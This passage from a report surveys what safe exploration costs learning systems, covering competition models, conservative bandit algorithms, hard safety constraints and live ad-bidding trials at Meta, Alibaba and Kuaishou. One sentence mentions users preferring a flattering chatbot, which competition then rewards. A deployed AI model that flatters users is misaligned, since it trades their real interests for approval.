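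When two services compete, the threshold depends on the user's patience instead of the firm's. If the user's discount rate is 5, the threshold rises to 76 per cent, so the services explore less than the monopolist. If the discount rate is 0.5, the threshold falls to 56 per cent and they explore more. A service that experiments more than the user would like loses that user to a rival that offers mass-market content. For a completely impatient user, the best algorithm is greedy, as in the competing bandits model.

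When competition discourages experimentation, users lose in the model of Aridor and colleagues because firms never discover better actions. In the model of Cao and colleagues, competition instead gives the user exactly the amount of exploration they would choose for themselves, while a monopolist may run too many experiments on an impatient user.

Competition can even push firms to invest in exploration. In simulations with a user discount rate of 1 and much more patient firms, two greedy services each earned 2.99 units. If only one switched to an algorithm that planned ahead, it earned 5.87 and its rival 0.97. If both switched, each earned 3.57. If the switch costs each firm between about 0.6 and 2.6 units, both firms switch and end up with less than if neither had. The advantage of switching shrinks as users become less patient. The claim that competition discourages exploration thus depends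 on users being impatient or on rivals being able to copy. These results come from proofs and simulations, so they don't show how common either condition is in real markets.

### Harm that users notice and harm that they do not

In these models, a bad trial is one that gives users poor service. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines the reward as the user's "satisfaction level", and Cao and colleagues measure whether the user likes the content. Competition can punish a harmful trial only if the harm lowers the measure used and users respond to the drop. A firm then has reason to adopt safeguards as well as to explore less, because keeping bad results away from users protects its reputation.

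Rare but serious harm may barely affect an average. If a trial seriously harms one user in 10,000 and the rest are as satisfied as before, average satisfaction falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. A score based on the last 100 users would include no such case about 99 per cent of the time. Users may also be unable to see the harm, for example if a new version of an app stores their private messages insecurely. Or they may enjoy the harmful behaviour, as when users preferred a flattering chatbot, and then the firm's reputation rises and competition rewards what it did.

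External harm creates the same problem. Suppose a delivery company can use a safe set of routes that satisfies 60 per cent of customers, or a faster set that satisfies 65 per cent but leads its drivers to injure more pedestrians. The pedestrians are not choosing between delivery companies, so their injuries do not affect the company's reputation. In the model, the faster routes are the better action, and a company that refuses to use them could lose every customer who compares it with its rivals.

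Less exploration would not protect the pedestrians either. If the faster routes are already the company's baseline policy, a greedy algorithm may keep using them and never discover a third set of routes that is both fast and safe. Copying by rivals discourages trials regardless of who might be hurt, but it gives a firm no reason to make its remaining trials safer. The same firm could therefore fit both this view and the race model by running fewer trials that might annoy its customers and taking less care to protect everyone else.

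## The view that safe learning costs little

The race model and the competing bandits model assume that careful learning puts a firm at a real disadvantage. Results in learning theory suggest that the disadvantage can be small. A well-designed algorithm can keep a firm's losses within a fixed limit and, over a long enough period, still earn almost as much as one without a limit. A firm using it would gain little by dropping the limit, however strong its rivals were.

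### A floor under revenue

The main technical case comes from Wu and colleagues, whose imaginary company could not afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue. Their rule applies in every round t, not just at the end:

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t.

The left side is the sum of the average rewards of the actions taken so far. On the right, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round, and α is the fraction of that reward the company is willing to lose.

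The company's running budget is the left side minus the right. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 each round. A baseline round then adds 0.05 to the budget. A round with an option that earns 0.4 on average removes 0.05 on average, and a round with one that earns nothing removes 0.45.

The company doesn't know what the alternatives earn, so the researchers' algorithm, Conservative UCB, has to estimate the budget. In each round it calculates a range for every option that very probably contains its true average. It then picks the option with the highest upper end, as the standard UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm does, because that option could be the best. Before trying it, the algorithm recalculates the budget, valuing every past trial and the proposed one at the lower end of its range. If the result is zero or more, the algorithm tries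 the option. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds to the budget.

The algorithm assigns an untested option a value of zero. After t − 1 baseline rounds the company has earned (t − 1)μ₀, and a first trial in round t is safe only if this total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t. At least (1 − α)/α baseline rounds must therefore come before the trial, which is 9 if α is 0.1 and 99 if α is 0.01.

At first, each later trial also needs nine baseline rounds when α is 0.1. The shop from the first section would send one visitor in ten to page B, as in an ordinary 10 per cent trial. But Conservative UCB increases the share as results come in. Once the lower end of an option's range rises above zero, its past trials have lost less reward than the algorithm assumed, which frees part of the budget. When the lower end passes (1 − α)μ₀, each further trial adds to the budget.

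### Saving first or exploring along the way

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays only the baseline until it has saved enough to cover the worst loss that ordinary UCB is likely to suffer over the whole period, then runs ordinary UCB freely. If that loss is R, saving takes R/(αμ₀) rounds. Ignoring slowly growing factors, R is about √(KT), where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline and T is the number of rounds. The worst-case regret is therefore of order √(KT)/(αμ₀). With μ₀ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the limit multiplies regret by about 20.

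Wu and colleagues proved that the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with T. Ordinary UCB already has regret of the order of the first term. The limit adds the second, which hardly grows however long the algorithm runs.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with a baseline that earned 0.5 on average, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. They averaged the results of about 4,000 runs for each setting. Over 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB did worse relative to ordinary UCB as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1, it did nearly as well as ordinary UCB when the runs were long enough.

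The paper's formulas allow a rough calculation of the amounts involved, assuming that every option earns exactly its average. With α at 0.1, the reward lost by playing the baseline instead of the best option would be:

| Method | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| BudgetFirst | 1,000 | 13,800 |
| Conservative UCB | 340 | 340 |

BudgetFirst would need about 13,500 rounds to save enough for a 10,000-round period, so it would never start exploring. Conservative UCB would play the baseline about 3,400 times, all within the first 4,400 rounds. Those plays would lose 340 in reward, which is about 6 per cent of what the best option would earn in 10,000 rounds and less than 0.1 per cent of what it would earn in a million. But ordinary UCB would lose only about 180 over 10,000 rounds, so the extra 340 would nearly triple the regret.

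Wu and colleagues proved that, over a long enough period, any algorithm that respects the floor will in some environment have a regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2. Conservative UCB matches this bound apart from constants and the factor L. The bound holds even if the floor applies only to the final total. In the simulation, an algorithm designed for that looser rule had low regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds.

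### Measured costs and better trials

More recent experiments had similar results. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies a revenue-style floor to algorithms that show two items at a time and learn which one people prefer. One constrained algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, while never exploring had 3.5 times the regret of the constrained algorithm. A second constrained algorithm had 2.69 times the regret of its counterpart, but that counterpart began about 14 per cent below the baseline and stayed under the floor for about 190 rounds, so some of its advantage came from violating the floor. Trials in online advertising and on robots, covered in later sections, are a better guide to how much safe learning reduces performance outside such experiments.

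Firms may also be able to learn more without taking any more risk. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes a common practice of giving, say, 95 per cent of traffic to the current policy and spreading the rest evenly over all the options. In its example, the current policy uses three options 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time, and a trial must earn at least 80 per cent of what that policy earns. Under that requirement, the common practice gives the options shares of 20.5, 31.5 and 48 per cent.

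Zhu and Kveton instead keep 80 per cent of each original share and give all the spare traffic to the least-used options, so the shares become 26, 26 and 48 per cent. Both methods meet the safety rule whatever the options earn, but this one gives the least-used option about a quarter more traffic than the usual method does, so the firm learns about it sooner.

### Who can afford a fixed cost

The term that the floor adds is about the same whether a firm has ten thousand users or ten million, so it affects the smaller firm more. In the calculation above, the floor adds about 3,400 baseline rounds before the algorithm can explore freely. A site with 10,000 visitors a day would complete these in about eight hours, and a site with 100 visitors a day would need about five weeks. A large incumbent therefore has little reason to drop the floor, while a newcomer trying to catch up has more.

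A floor also does not stop users from leaving. It limits how far a firm's average service can fall, which should reduce the damage to its reputation. But in the strictest version of the competing bandits model, a firm that explores within a 10 per cent limit would still lose its users to a greedy rival. The theorems also cover only lost reward, not the expense of running trials safely.

### When the floor becomes expensive

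A fixed loss matters most over a short period, and it grows as the limit gets tighter. With four alternatives and a baseline that earns 0.5, the floor accounts for the larger part of the lower bound in any period shorter than about 3,100 rounds if α is 0.01, or about 311,000 rounds if α is 0.001. The loss can still be small under a very tight limit if the baseline is nearly as good as the best option and the other options are clearly worse, because the baseline rounds then lose little and the algorithm soon rejects the bad options.

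A firm could also require the algorithm to meet the floor only at checkpoints. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) proves that the floor then has less effect on regret, and that the effect eventually disappears as the checkpoints become rarer. But the firm has to tolerate larger losses between checkpoints.

Conservative UCB doesn't need to know in advance what the baseline earns, because it can estimate this from the baseline rounds it plays anyway. Wu and colleagues found that the guarantee stays almost the same, with the constant in the main added term rising from 6 to 7. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also handles an unknown baseline, in a setting where the best action depends on the user.

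Changing conditions are a more serious problem. All the guarantees above assume that each option's average reward stays the same. Wu and colleagues also studied an adversarial setting, in which the alternatives' rewards can follow any sequence, including one designed to mislead the algorithm. The added term in their guarantee then rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)². With μ₀ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the factor 1/(αμ₀) is 20, and its square is 400. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether a better algorithm would avoid this increase.

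*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) sets a stricter goal for adversarial conditions, which is to keep the total loss compared with the baseline nearly constant, however long the algorithm runs. It cites an earlier proof by Tor Lattimore that, if the baseline is a single fixed action, an algorithm that meets this goal has worst-case regret that grows in proportion to T, because it can hardly ever try any other action.

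Their solution requires a baseline that gives every action at least a small probability δ. Their algorithm starts close to this baseline and doubles the weight on its own choices each time those choices have measurably beaten the baseline by a set margin, so earlier gains offset losses from later exploration. Its regret grows as √(T/δ), which they show is nearly the best possible. With 100 actions and a δ of 1 in 1,000, this is about three times the usual rate without a safety requirement, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) also uses a baseline that covers every action, so its algorithm learns from the rounds in which it follows the baseline.

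Slow feedback reduces performance further, and delays can range from seconds for a click to months for a patient's outcome. If the results of a harmful trial arrive late, the algorithm may repeat the mistake many times in the meantime, building up what Hu and colleagues call a "hidden debt". Their algorithm therefore requires a larger margin before it explores more. Its regret rises by about √(D/δ), where D is the sum of all the delays, and they prove that any algorithm meeting their safety goal must sometimes incur about this much extra regret.

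### Harm that later gains cannot repay

A revenue floor lets good rounds make up for bad ones. After a million baseline rounds with α at 0.1, the company could earn nothing for 111,000 rounds in a row without breaking its rule. A shop might accept that lost revenue to find a better page, but a hospital could not justify 111,000 failed treatments by pointing to the million that went well before them.

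A hard safety constraint requires the expected harm from an action, such as the probability of injury, to stay below a limit τ in every round with high probability. Good results in earlier rounds do not relax the limit. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, contrast this with a soft constraint, which permits violations as long as their total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

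Under a hard constraint, the learner has to avoid unsafe actions before it knows which ones they are. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis studied this problem for linear bandits in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019). In a linear bandit, a list of numbers describes each action, and the action's average loss is a weighted sum of those numbers. The same unknown weights apply to every action, so trying one gives information about others. In one of their examples, an operator adjusts electricity prices to manage demand and must never overload the grid while it learns how customers respond.

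Their algorithm first picks random actions from a small region that is safe whatever the weights are. It uses the results to estimate the weights and widens the region to include every action that would be safe under all plausible estimates. It then chooses the action in this region that could turn out best. The best safe action may lie outside the region for a long time, and the researchers call the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

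The size of this loss depends on where the best action lies. If it is inside the safety limit by a known margin, the algorithm can learn enough in a short first phase, and regret over T rounds grows at about the usual rate of √T. If the best action is exactly on the limit, or the margin is unknown, the guarantee weakens to about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The worse case may be common, since a machine often does more useful work the closer it runs to its limit.

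Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, achieved a rate of about √T in a setting where the learner also observes a cost signal after each action. They assume that it starts with a known safe action, which they call "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round. The safe action's quality determines the price of safety. Their bound multiplies the usual regret by about

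1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

where r₀ is the safe action's reward, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and c₀ is its cost. If the safe action earns 0.8 and its cost is 0.1 below the limit, the multiplier is 3. If its cost is only 0.01 below the limit, the multiplier is 21.

Genalti and colleagues proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Their lower bound includes a term (Δ/ρ)√T, where Δ is how much worse the known safe strategy performs than the best safe one, and ρ is the margin by which the known strategy meets the constraint. A firm therefore loses little performance by learning safely if its current practice is already good and well within the limit, but loses a lot if that practice is poor or barely safe. They also cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee that regret and total violations both grow more slowly than T when the losses and the safety constraints can both change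 adversarially.

The order of trials can also matter. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least that of a safe option worth 0. In a simplified version of the paper's example, one untested option has an expected value of 2 and another has an expected value of −1. A lottery that picks the first a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time has an expected value of 0, so the rule permits it. If the learner instead tries the first option alone and finds that it is bad, it can no longer offset the second option's negative expected value. It must then use the safe option forever, even if the second option is excellent.

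Rules about expected values can still expose individuals to serious danger. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, use the example of a clinical trial with a risk limit for every patient, so that low risk for one patient cannot offset high risk for another. But the limit applies to a patient's average risk across the treatments they might be randomly assigned, not to the risk of the treatment they receive. Suppose the limit is a 2 per cent chance of serious harm and the standard treatment carries a 1 per cent chance. The rule would allow a 1 in 99 chance of assigning the patient a treatment that seriously harms everyone who takes it. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead requires the cost that actually occurs to stay below the limit with high probability.

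When harm is irreparable, even a very low average risk may be too high. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in each round has a 63 per cent chance of causing one within 10,000 rounds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore require the total chance of catastrophe to approach that of a trusted mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical system. They proved that, in general, an algorithm that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

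The algorithm can learn if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. It asks for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to actions that permanently change the system's surroundings.

Plaut and colleagues proved that the share of rounds in which the system asks its mentor for help eventually falls towards zero, but it may fall slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound allows about 100,000 requests in a million rounds if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if ten numbers do. The mentor's time could then become the largest cost of learning safely, and a firm could undercut its rivals by having its system ask for help less often than the guarantee requires.

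## What safe learning has cost in online advertising

Online advertising is a good place to measure the cost of learning safely, because a platform can run two versions of a program for thousands of advertisers and compare the results within days. The clearest figures come from automated bidding, in which a program learns how much to offer for each chance to show an ad. Experiments on video recommendation add evidence about the later benefits of exploration.

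### Bidding with the advertiser's money

When someone opens a page or an app with space for an ad, the platform auctions that space in a fraction of a second. Advertisers can't follow thousands of auctions a second, so they give the platform a budget and a goal, such as getting the most sales, and the platform's program bids for them. Bidding too high uses up the budget early on expensive space, and bidding too low leaves money unspent. The best bid depends on the time of day and on what other advertisers offer, so a program that never varies its bids learns little about what else might work.

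The platform decides what to try, but the advertiser pays for it. When a trial goes badly, the advertiser gets less for its budget. The platform may lose revenue later if disappointed advertisers spend less or leave. An experimental bid that loses can also raise the price another advertiser pays, because in a common type of auction the winner pays the second-highest bid.

### Meta's two-week trial

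*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta improved a bidder that was already in use. Every minute, the bidder calculated a new bid for each campaign using a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. The researchers considered it unsafe to let a half-trained program bid in live auctions, even on a small share of traffic. They wrote that at Meta's scale, a slightly worse program could lose the company millions of dollars within hours.

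They still used the formula to set bids, but multiplied each bid by 1 + ε, where ε was a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. About 95 per cent of bids therefore stayed within 10 per cent of the usual bid. The noise had to be proportional to the bid because suitable bids can differ by several orders of magnitude, so a fixed amount of noise would have been far too large for the small bids and barely changed the large ones.

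This small amount of noise reduced performance by about 0.5 per cent. The researchers say this was close to the most Meta would accept for two weeks, even on a fraction of its traffic. With more noise, they could have learned what happens further from the usual bids, but the loss would have been too large for them to collect much data.

The trial produced records of about 200,000 week-long campaigns, containing 1.2 billion bidding decisions. The team then trained the bidder offline, using only these records. A program trained this way may overrate bids that hardly appear in the records, because it has no evidence there to correct the error. To counter this, the team used conservative Q-learning, which penalises such bids by lowering their estimated value. In a simulator, a weak penalty made training unstable and a strong one left the bidder almost unchanged, while an intermediate one gave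 steady gains of more than 0.5 per cent. Training also used neural networks, but the team discarded them afterwards and deployed the original formula with new numbers.

Two live A/B tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, then compared the new bidder with the old one. The gain was 0.17 per cent in the first test, run before launch (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30), and 0.16 per cent in the second, run after launch.

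These gains are small, but the trial probably paid for itself quickly. If it had covered all of Meta's traffic, a gain of 0.17 per cent would have taken about six weeks to make up for two weeks at a loss of 0.5 per cent. If it covered a tenth of the traffic, that would have taken about four days. However, the advertisers in the trial bore the whole loss, while every advertiser using the new bidder shared the gain.

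The 0.5 per cent is the cost of exploring and doesn't include the cost of keeping that exploration safe, which is harder to see. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only bidders that fit the old formula and stay close to its old behaviour. A much better bidder may exist outside that range, but this trial could not find it because Meta was cautious.

### When the simulator picks the wrong policy

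A platform can avoid live trials by training its bidder in a simulator. To measure how badly this can go wrong, Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, scored ten bidding policies at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in a simulator built from past auctions, then ran live A/B tests of all ten.

The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the live tests, at −2.50 per cent. The one that ranked third came last, and the live winner, at +4.40 per cent, had ranked seventh. On average, the simulator's top four lost 0.35 per cent in live use and the other six gained 3.15 per cent. A firm that deployed the simulator's first choice would have done 6.9 percentage points worse than with the best policy. The simulator's ranking was no guide to which policy to deploy, though ten policies are too few to show that it systematically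 ranked better policies lower.

Mou and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap between the simulator and the live system. The live system first uses rough estimates to narrow about a million candidate advertisers to about a hundred, then holds the auction among them. The simulator included only the auction stage because simulating both would have needed too much computing power. It also kept market prices fixed, whereas real prices change as other advertisers change their bids.

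Better records can make simulators more useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an earlier Alibaba system for search ads that trained in a simulator replaying complete auction logs. In a 2018 live test with a thousand competing advertisers, the system increased purchases per unit of cost by 13 per cent.

### A safety zone around the trusted bid

Mou and colleagues abandoned the simulator and explored in live auctions within limits. Their program starts from a trusted policy and may depart from its bid by at most ξ, for at most k consecutive time steps in a day. They proved, under some assumptions about the auctions, that the value an advertiser wins over the rest of the day cannot change faster than a fixed rate L as the bid changes. Leaving aside a discount for later rewards, k exploratory steps can therefore lose at most L·ξ·k. To keep the loss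 below a limit ε, the program needs

ξ ≤ ε/(L·k).

So exploring for twice as many steps halves the leeway for each bid. The researchers set ε at 5 per cent of what the trusted policy would win in a day. Like the revenue floors in the previous section, this rule limits only the total loss.

The zone limits losses, but the program still has to choose a bid inside it. The simplest way is to add random noise to the trusted bid. Mou and colleagues instead favoured bids that the policy in training predicted would do well, and penalised distance from the trusted bid. They compared both methods with the trusted policy in live tests on 1,300 advertisers. Plain noise reduced the value of the ad space that advertisers won by 3.32 per cent, and the guided method reduced it by 1.83 per cent, just over half as much. Both losses were under the 5 per cent limit.

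The advertisers also spent 1.11 per cent more during these trials with plain noise and 0.67 per cent more with the guided method. As a result of both changes, they paid about 4.6 per cent more per unit of value with plain noise and about 2.5 per cent more with the guided method.

Alibaba then alternated between collecting data from 10,000 advertisers and retraining the bidder. The first version, trained only on records of the trusted policy before any exploration, beat a leading simulator-trained method by 3.20 per cent in live tests. The next three versions beat it by 3.41, 3.57 and 3.75 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing simulated data with real data, and three rounds of exploration added about half a percentage point.

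### Deciding bid by bid

A fixed zone rules out good bids as well as bad ones. In a later study at Alibaba, *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the zone with a decision at each step. The program estimates how much the advertiser would win that day if it tried an exploratory bid and then returned to a safe policy. This estimate is the amount already won plus a prediction for the rest of the day. The program tries the bid if the total is at least (1 − ε) times the safe policy's usual daily total, and otherwise makes the safe bid.

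Suppose the safe policy usually wins 100 units a day and the program may fall at most 5 per cent short of that. If the advertiser has won 52 units by noon and the program predicts another 44 after an exploratory bid, the total is 96 and the program tries the bid. If it predicts only 42, the total is 94 and it uses the safe policy instead. Winning more in the morning therefore lets the program take more risk in the afternoon.

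In simulation, the researchers compared this rule with two stricter methods and with no safety limit at all, always starting from the same bidder and retraining it on the data collected:

| Limit on exploration | Improvement after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 15.16% |
| Choice between exploratory and safe bids | 10.92% |
| Fixed zone around the safe bid | 3.28% |
| Much less noise | 2.34% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards, because the program without a limit was also exploring. The program lost almost four-fifths of the possible improvement with the fixed zone and a little over a quarter with the newer rule. The choice between the two safeguards therefore mattered more than the choice between the newer rule and no safeguard. However, the result comes from a simulated auction, and the work of Mou and colleagues gives reason to be careful with such simulations.

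In simulation, the rule also kept losses within the set limit, though it guarantees this only on average. With a limit of 40 per cent, the actual loss was about 20 per cent, and with limits of 10 per cent or less, the exploring program did slightly better than the safe one.

In live use, the team collected a day of data from 20,000 campaigns in each round and then tested the retrained bidder on 1,500 campaigns for ten days. Over four rounds, its advantage over a fixed policy grew from 1.82 to 3.59 per cent. Four consecutive rounds take more than six weeks, nearly all of it for testing, so a firm in a hurry would save more time by shortening the tests than by exploring more boldly.

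### What exploration earns back

The bidding studies measure what exploration costs during a trial and how good the next bidder is, but they don't fully separate the two effects. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), a paper by engineers at Meta, separates them for Facebook Watch, a video service that recommended clips to more than a billion people a month. The engineers divided users into four groups. Two groups saw exploratory videos, from creators they had not watched before, in about 6 per cent of the places in their feeds. The other two saw none. Within each pair, one group received recommendations from a model trained partly on exploration data and the other from a model trained without it. Both models had the same amount of training data.

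Showing exploratory videos without learning from them reduced engagement by 0.53 per cent, which implies that these videos attracted roughly 9 per cent less engagement than the ones they replaced. Learning from the data without showing exploratory videos increased engagement by 0.28 per cent. Users who got both showed no significant change in viewing or in how often they returned, but they formed 3.5 per cent more lasting connections with creators. The engineers had found that such connections go along with higher engagement later.

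Rawat describes a similar experiment at YouTube that found a smaller benefit. Training on data that included a 5 per cent slice of exploratory traffic increased watch time by 0.07 per cent compared with training on the same amount of ordinary data.

Exploration can also help new videos find an audience, a benefit that ordinary A/B tests can miss. Once a video finds its audience, it becomes popular with users in the control group too, so the difference between the groups understates the gain. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, dealt with this on a large short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 per cent of users would see only 5 per cent of the videos, and another 5 per cent of users would see only a different 5 per cent of the videos.

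In the group with exploration, the feed reserved places for new and little-known videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it had to compete normally. The number of videos that gained more than 100 further positive responses within a week rose by 119 per cent. Over three months, the number that gained more than 10 million rose by 54 per cent, so exploration was also finding future hits.

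To connect this with users' satisfaction, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test in which they hid a random share of videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. The link is indirect, since hiding videos at random differs from never discovering them. Still, the result suggests that a short A/B test is biased against exploration, because it records the loss at once and ends before most of the benefit arrives. A firm that must show results before a rival's next release would be especially likely to undervalue exploration for this reason.

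### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Despite these studies, live exploration is still not standard practice in bidding. *DRIVE* (2026) describes learning in live auctions as generally impractical because exploratory bids may cost too much, and *PlatformBid* (2026) treats training on past logs as the mainstream approach. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports that many industrial systems train offline for safety and stability. Much of the industry therefore gives up learning strategies that differ much from what its current bidders already do, in exchange for safety.

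A newer approach lets a system learn live but restricts what it can choose. In *HOBA*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), engineers at Kuaishou, trained between five and ten bidders offline. A learning program selects one of them every two minutes, and the bidders don't change while in use. Once an hour, a language model adjusts the upper and lower limits on bids, and a further rule usually keeps each bid within 20 per cent of the last one. A bad trial therefore lasts two minutes and uses a bidder that engineers have already checked. On a standard benchmark, a version that picked bidders at random scored about 8 per cent below the best single bidder, which suggests roughly how much careless exploration could lose even among approved bidders.

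The engineers released the system in stages in December 2025. It handled 5 per cent of ads in the first week, 20 per cent in the second, and all of them from December 15. In the second week it raised the value of advertisers' sales and other results by 8.1 per cent, and the share of campaigns that kept to their target cost rose from 90.0 to 93.2 per cent.

The second-week gain was worth $1.5 million on a fifth of the ads, which suggests about $7.5 million a week on all of them. By this rough estimate, holding the system back from 95 per cent of ads in the first week and 80 per cent in the second cost advertisers about $13 million in value, though the engineers couldn't have known this beforehand.

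Platforms explore more freely when they choose what to show. *PinDCO* (2026) describes a system that usually shows the highest-scoring version of an ad but picks another at random in a fixed share of cases, because new versions keep arriving and users' tastes keep changing. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) reports a replay of past records in which always choosing the version with the best estimated average improved results by 9.51 per cent over a simple baseline, while Thompson sampling, which explores, improved them by 8.14 per cent. Exploration therefore reduced the improvement by 1.37 percentage points. This figure includes all of the loss from exploring but none of the benefit, because an algorithm cannot gain from its discoveries in a replay.

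A platform can also limit the loss by reserving the most visible positions for items with proven results. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives the example of a page with 30 slots. Reserving the top 20 instead of only the top 3 puts less revenue at risk, but the platform learns about new items more slowly.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a program recently deployed on an Android app store in Asia to decide how many ads to place above the ordinary results of each search. For 90 per cent of users, the program always chooses the number that looks best on recent data. The remaining 10 per cent provide the exploration. Half of them always see one ad, as everyone did before, and the rest always see a fixed number between two and six. Over 22 days and 77.6 million searches, the program earned about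 as much as always showing five ads, and users installed about 3 per cent more apps. Results for all users together were close to those for the 90 per cent alone, so the permanent exploration did little harm to revenue or installs.

### What these limits leave out

In most of these studies, a safe trial is one that doesn't lose much revenue, advertising value or engagement. Such a trial can still be bad for users. In an earlier 66-day experiment in the app store, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan found that going from one ad to six raised revenue per user by 43 per cent, while app installs fell by up to 5 per cent and daily engagement by up to 2.2 per cent. The version that served users worst would have passed a limit on lost revenue. Their program avoids this by maximising a weighted sum of revenue and installs. They had no data on the long-run value of an extra install, so they chose the weight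 mainly to put the two quantities on a similar scale.

Exploration can also make money for a platform at its customers' expense. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025), a study of an ad platform in Asia, found that the platform would earn the most by exploring considerably more than learning alone requires. To explore more, the platform gives a new advertiser's ad a more optimistic initial score. This often places the new advertiser just behind the established winner, who then faces closer competition, and the platform's revenue rises.

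The results do not include counts of harmful ads. If a bidding program learns to find more buyers for a fake medicine, its measured performance improves, so a 5 per cent limit on lost value does not restrict it. Before exploring, the engineers at Facebook Watch did filter out creators of low-quality videos, including those who used misleading tricks to attract viewers. This kind of check is separate from the exploration budget, and a firm could weaken it without changing the figures these studies report.

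The studies also provide little evidence about rivalry between platforms, since none compares firms that face more competition with firms that face less. The app store has over 70 per cent of its market and was willing to explore on a tenth of its users. This fits the idea that dominant firms can afford to explore, but a single case cannot show that its market position was the reason. Rawat does report an effect of competition between advertisers on the same platform. When ten advertisers with no keywords in common used a version of Alibaba's 2018 bidder that ignored other bidders, purchases per unit of cost rose by 35 per cent. With a thousand competing advertisers, the same version gained only 6 per cent. Learning was worth less to each advertiser when its rivals were learning too, which could weaken the case for paying for trials.

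Published figures may also make safe exploration look cheaper than it usually is. Rawat notes that field applications of this kind of learning are rare outside a few areas and seldom adequately documented. Firms have more reason to publish a trial that cost 0.5 per cent and led to a better product than one that upset advertisers and taught the firm nothing.

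## What safe learning has cost in automated trading

Banks, funds and specialist trading firms use programs to decide when to trade, at what price and in what quantity. Some of these programs learn from their results, as automated bidders do in advertising. An advertising platform can spread a trial over thousands of campaigns and compare the results within days. Trials are harder to run in a financial market because they can move the price the program is learning about, and other traders watch for such moves.

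### What an exploratory order costs

Suppose a pension fund's program has to buy 10,000 shares. The highest bid is $19.99. Sellers are offering 2,000 shares at $20.01, 3,000 at $20.02 and 5,000 at $20.03. If the program buys everything at once, it pays $230 more than it would at the midpoint of $20.00. If it buys 2,000 shares at a time and new sellers keep arriving at $20.01, it pays only $100 more.

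The slower method can go wrong too. After two purchases, other traders may guess that a large buyer is in the market and raise their offers to $20.03. The extra cost is then $220, almost as much as if the fund had bought everything at once. A rival that guesses early enough can buy shares first and sell them to the fund at the higher price. In the model by Brânzei and Peres, rivals could only copy what the explorer found, but here they can profit from the fund's trial purchases.

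It is also hard to tell whether a new method works. Suppose a new way of placing orders saves 0.01 per cent of an order's value on average, while unrelated price movements typically raise or lower the cost of an order by 0.5 per cent. Detecting the saving would take 40,000 orders per method, by the same rule of thumb that gave the online shop 8,300 visitors per page. A firm that places 200 such orders a day would need about 19 months to finish the test, and the market might have changed by then. If each order were worth $1 million and the new method were worse by 0.01 per cent instead of better, the test would cost $4 million. When a broker runs the test on its clients' orders, the clients pay for it, as advertisers did in the bidding trials.

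### Learning from old prices

A trading firm can instead train the program on recorded prices, but it has only one history of each market, and that history shows what happened without the order the firm now wants to test. Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Rawat points out that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators, and that researchers usually own a simulator and can generate millions of trials at almost no cost.

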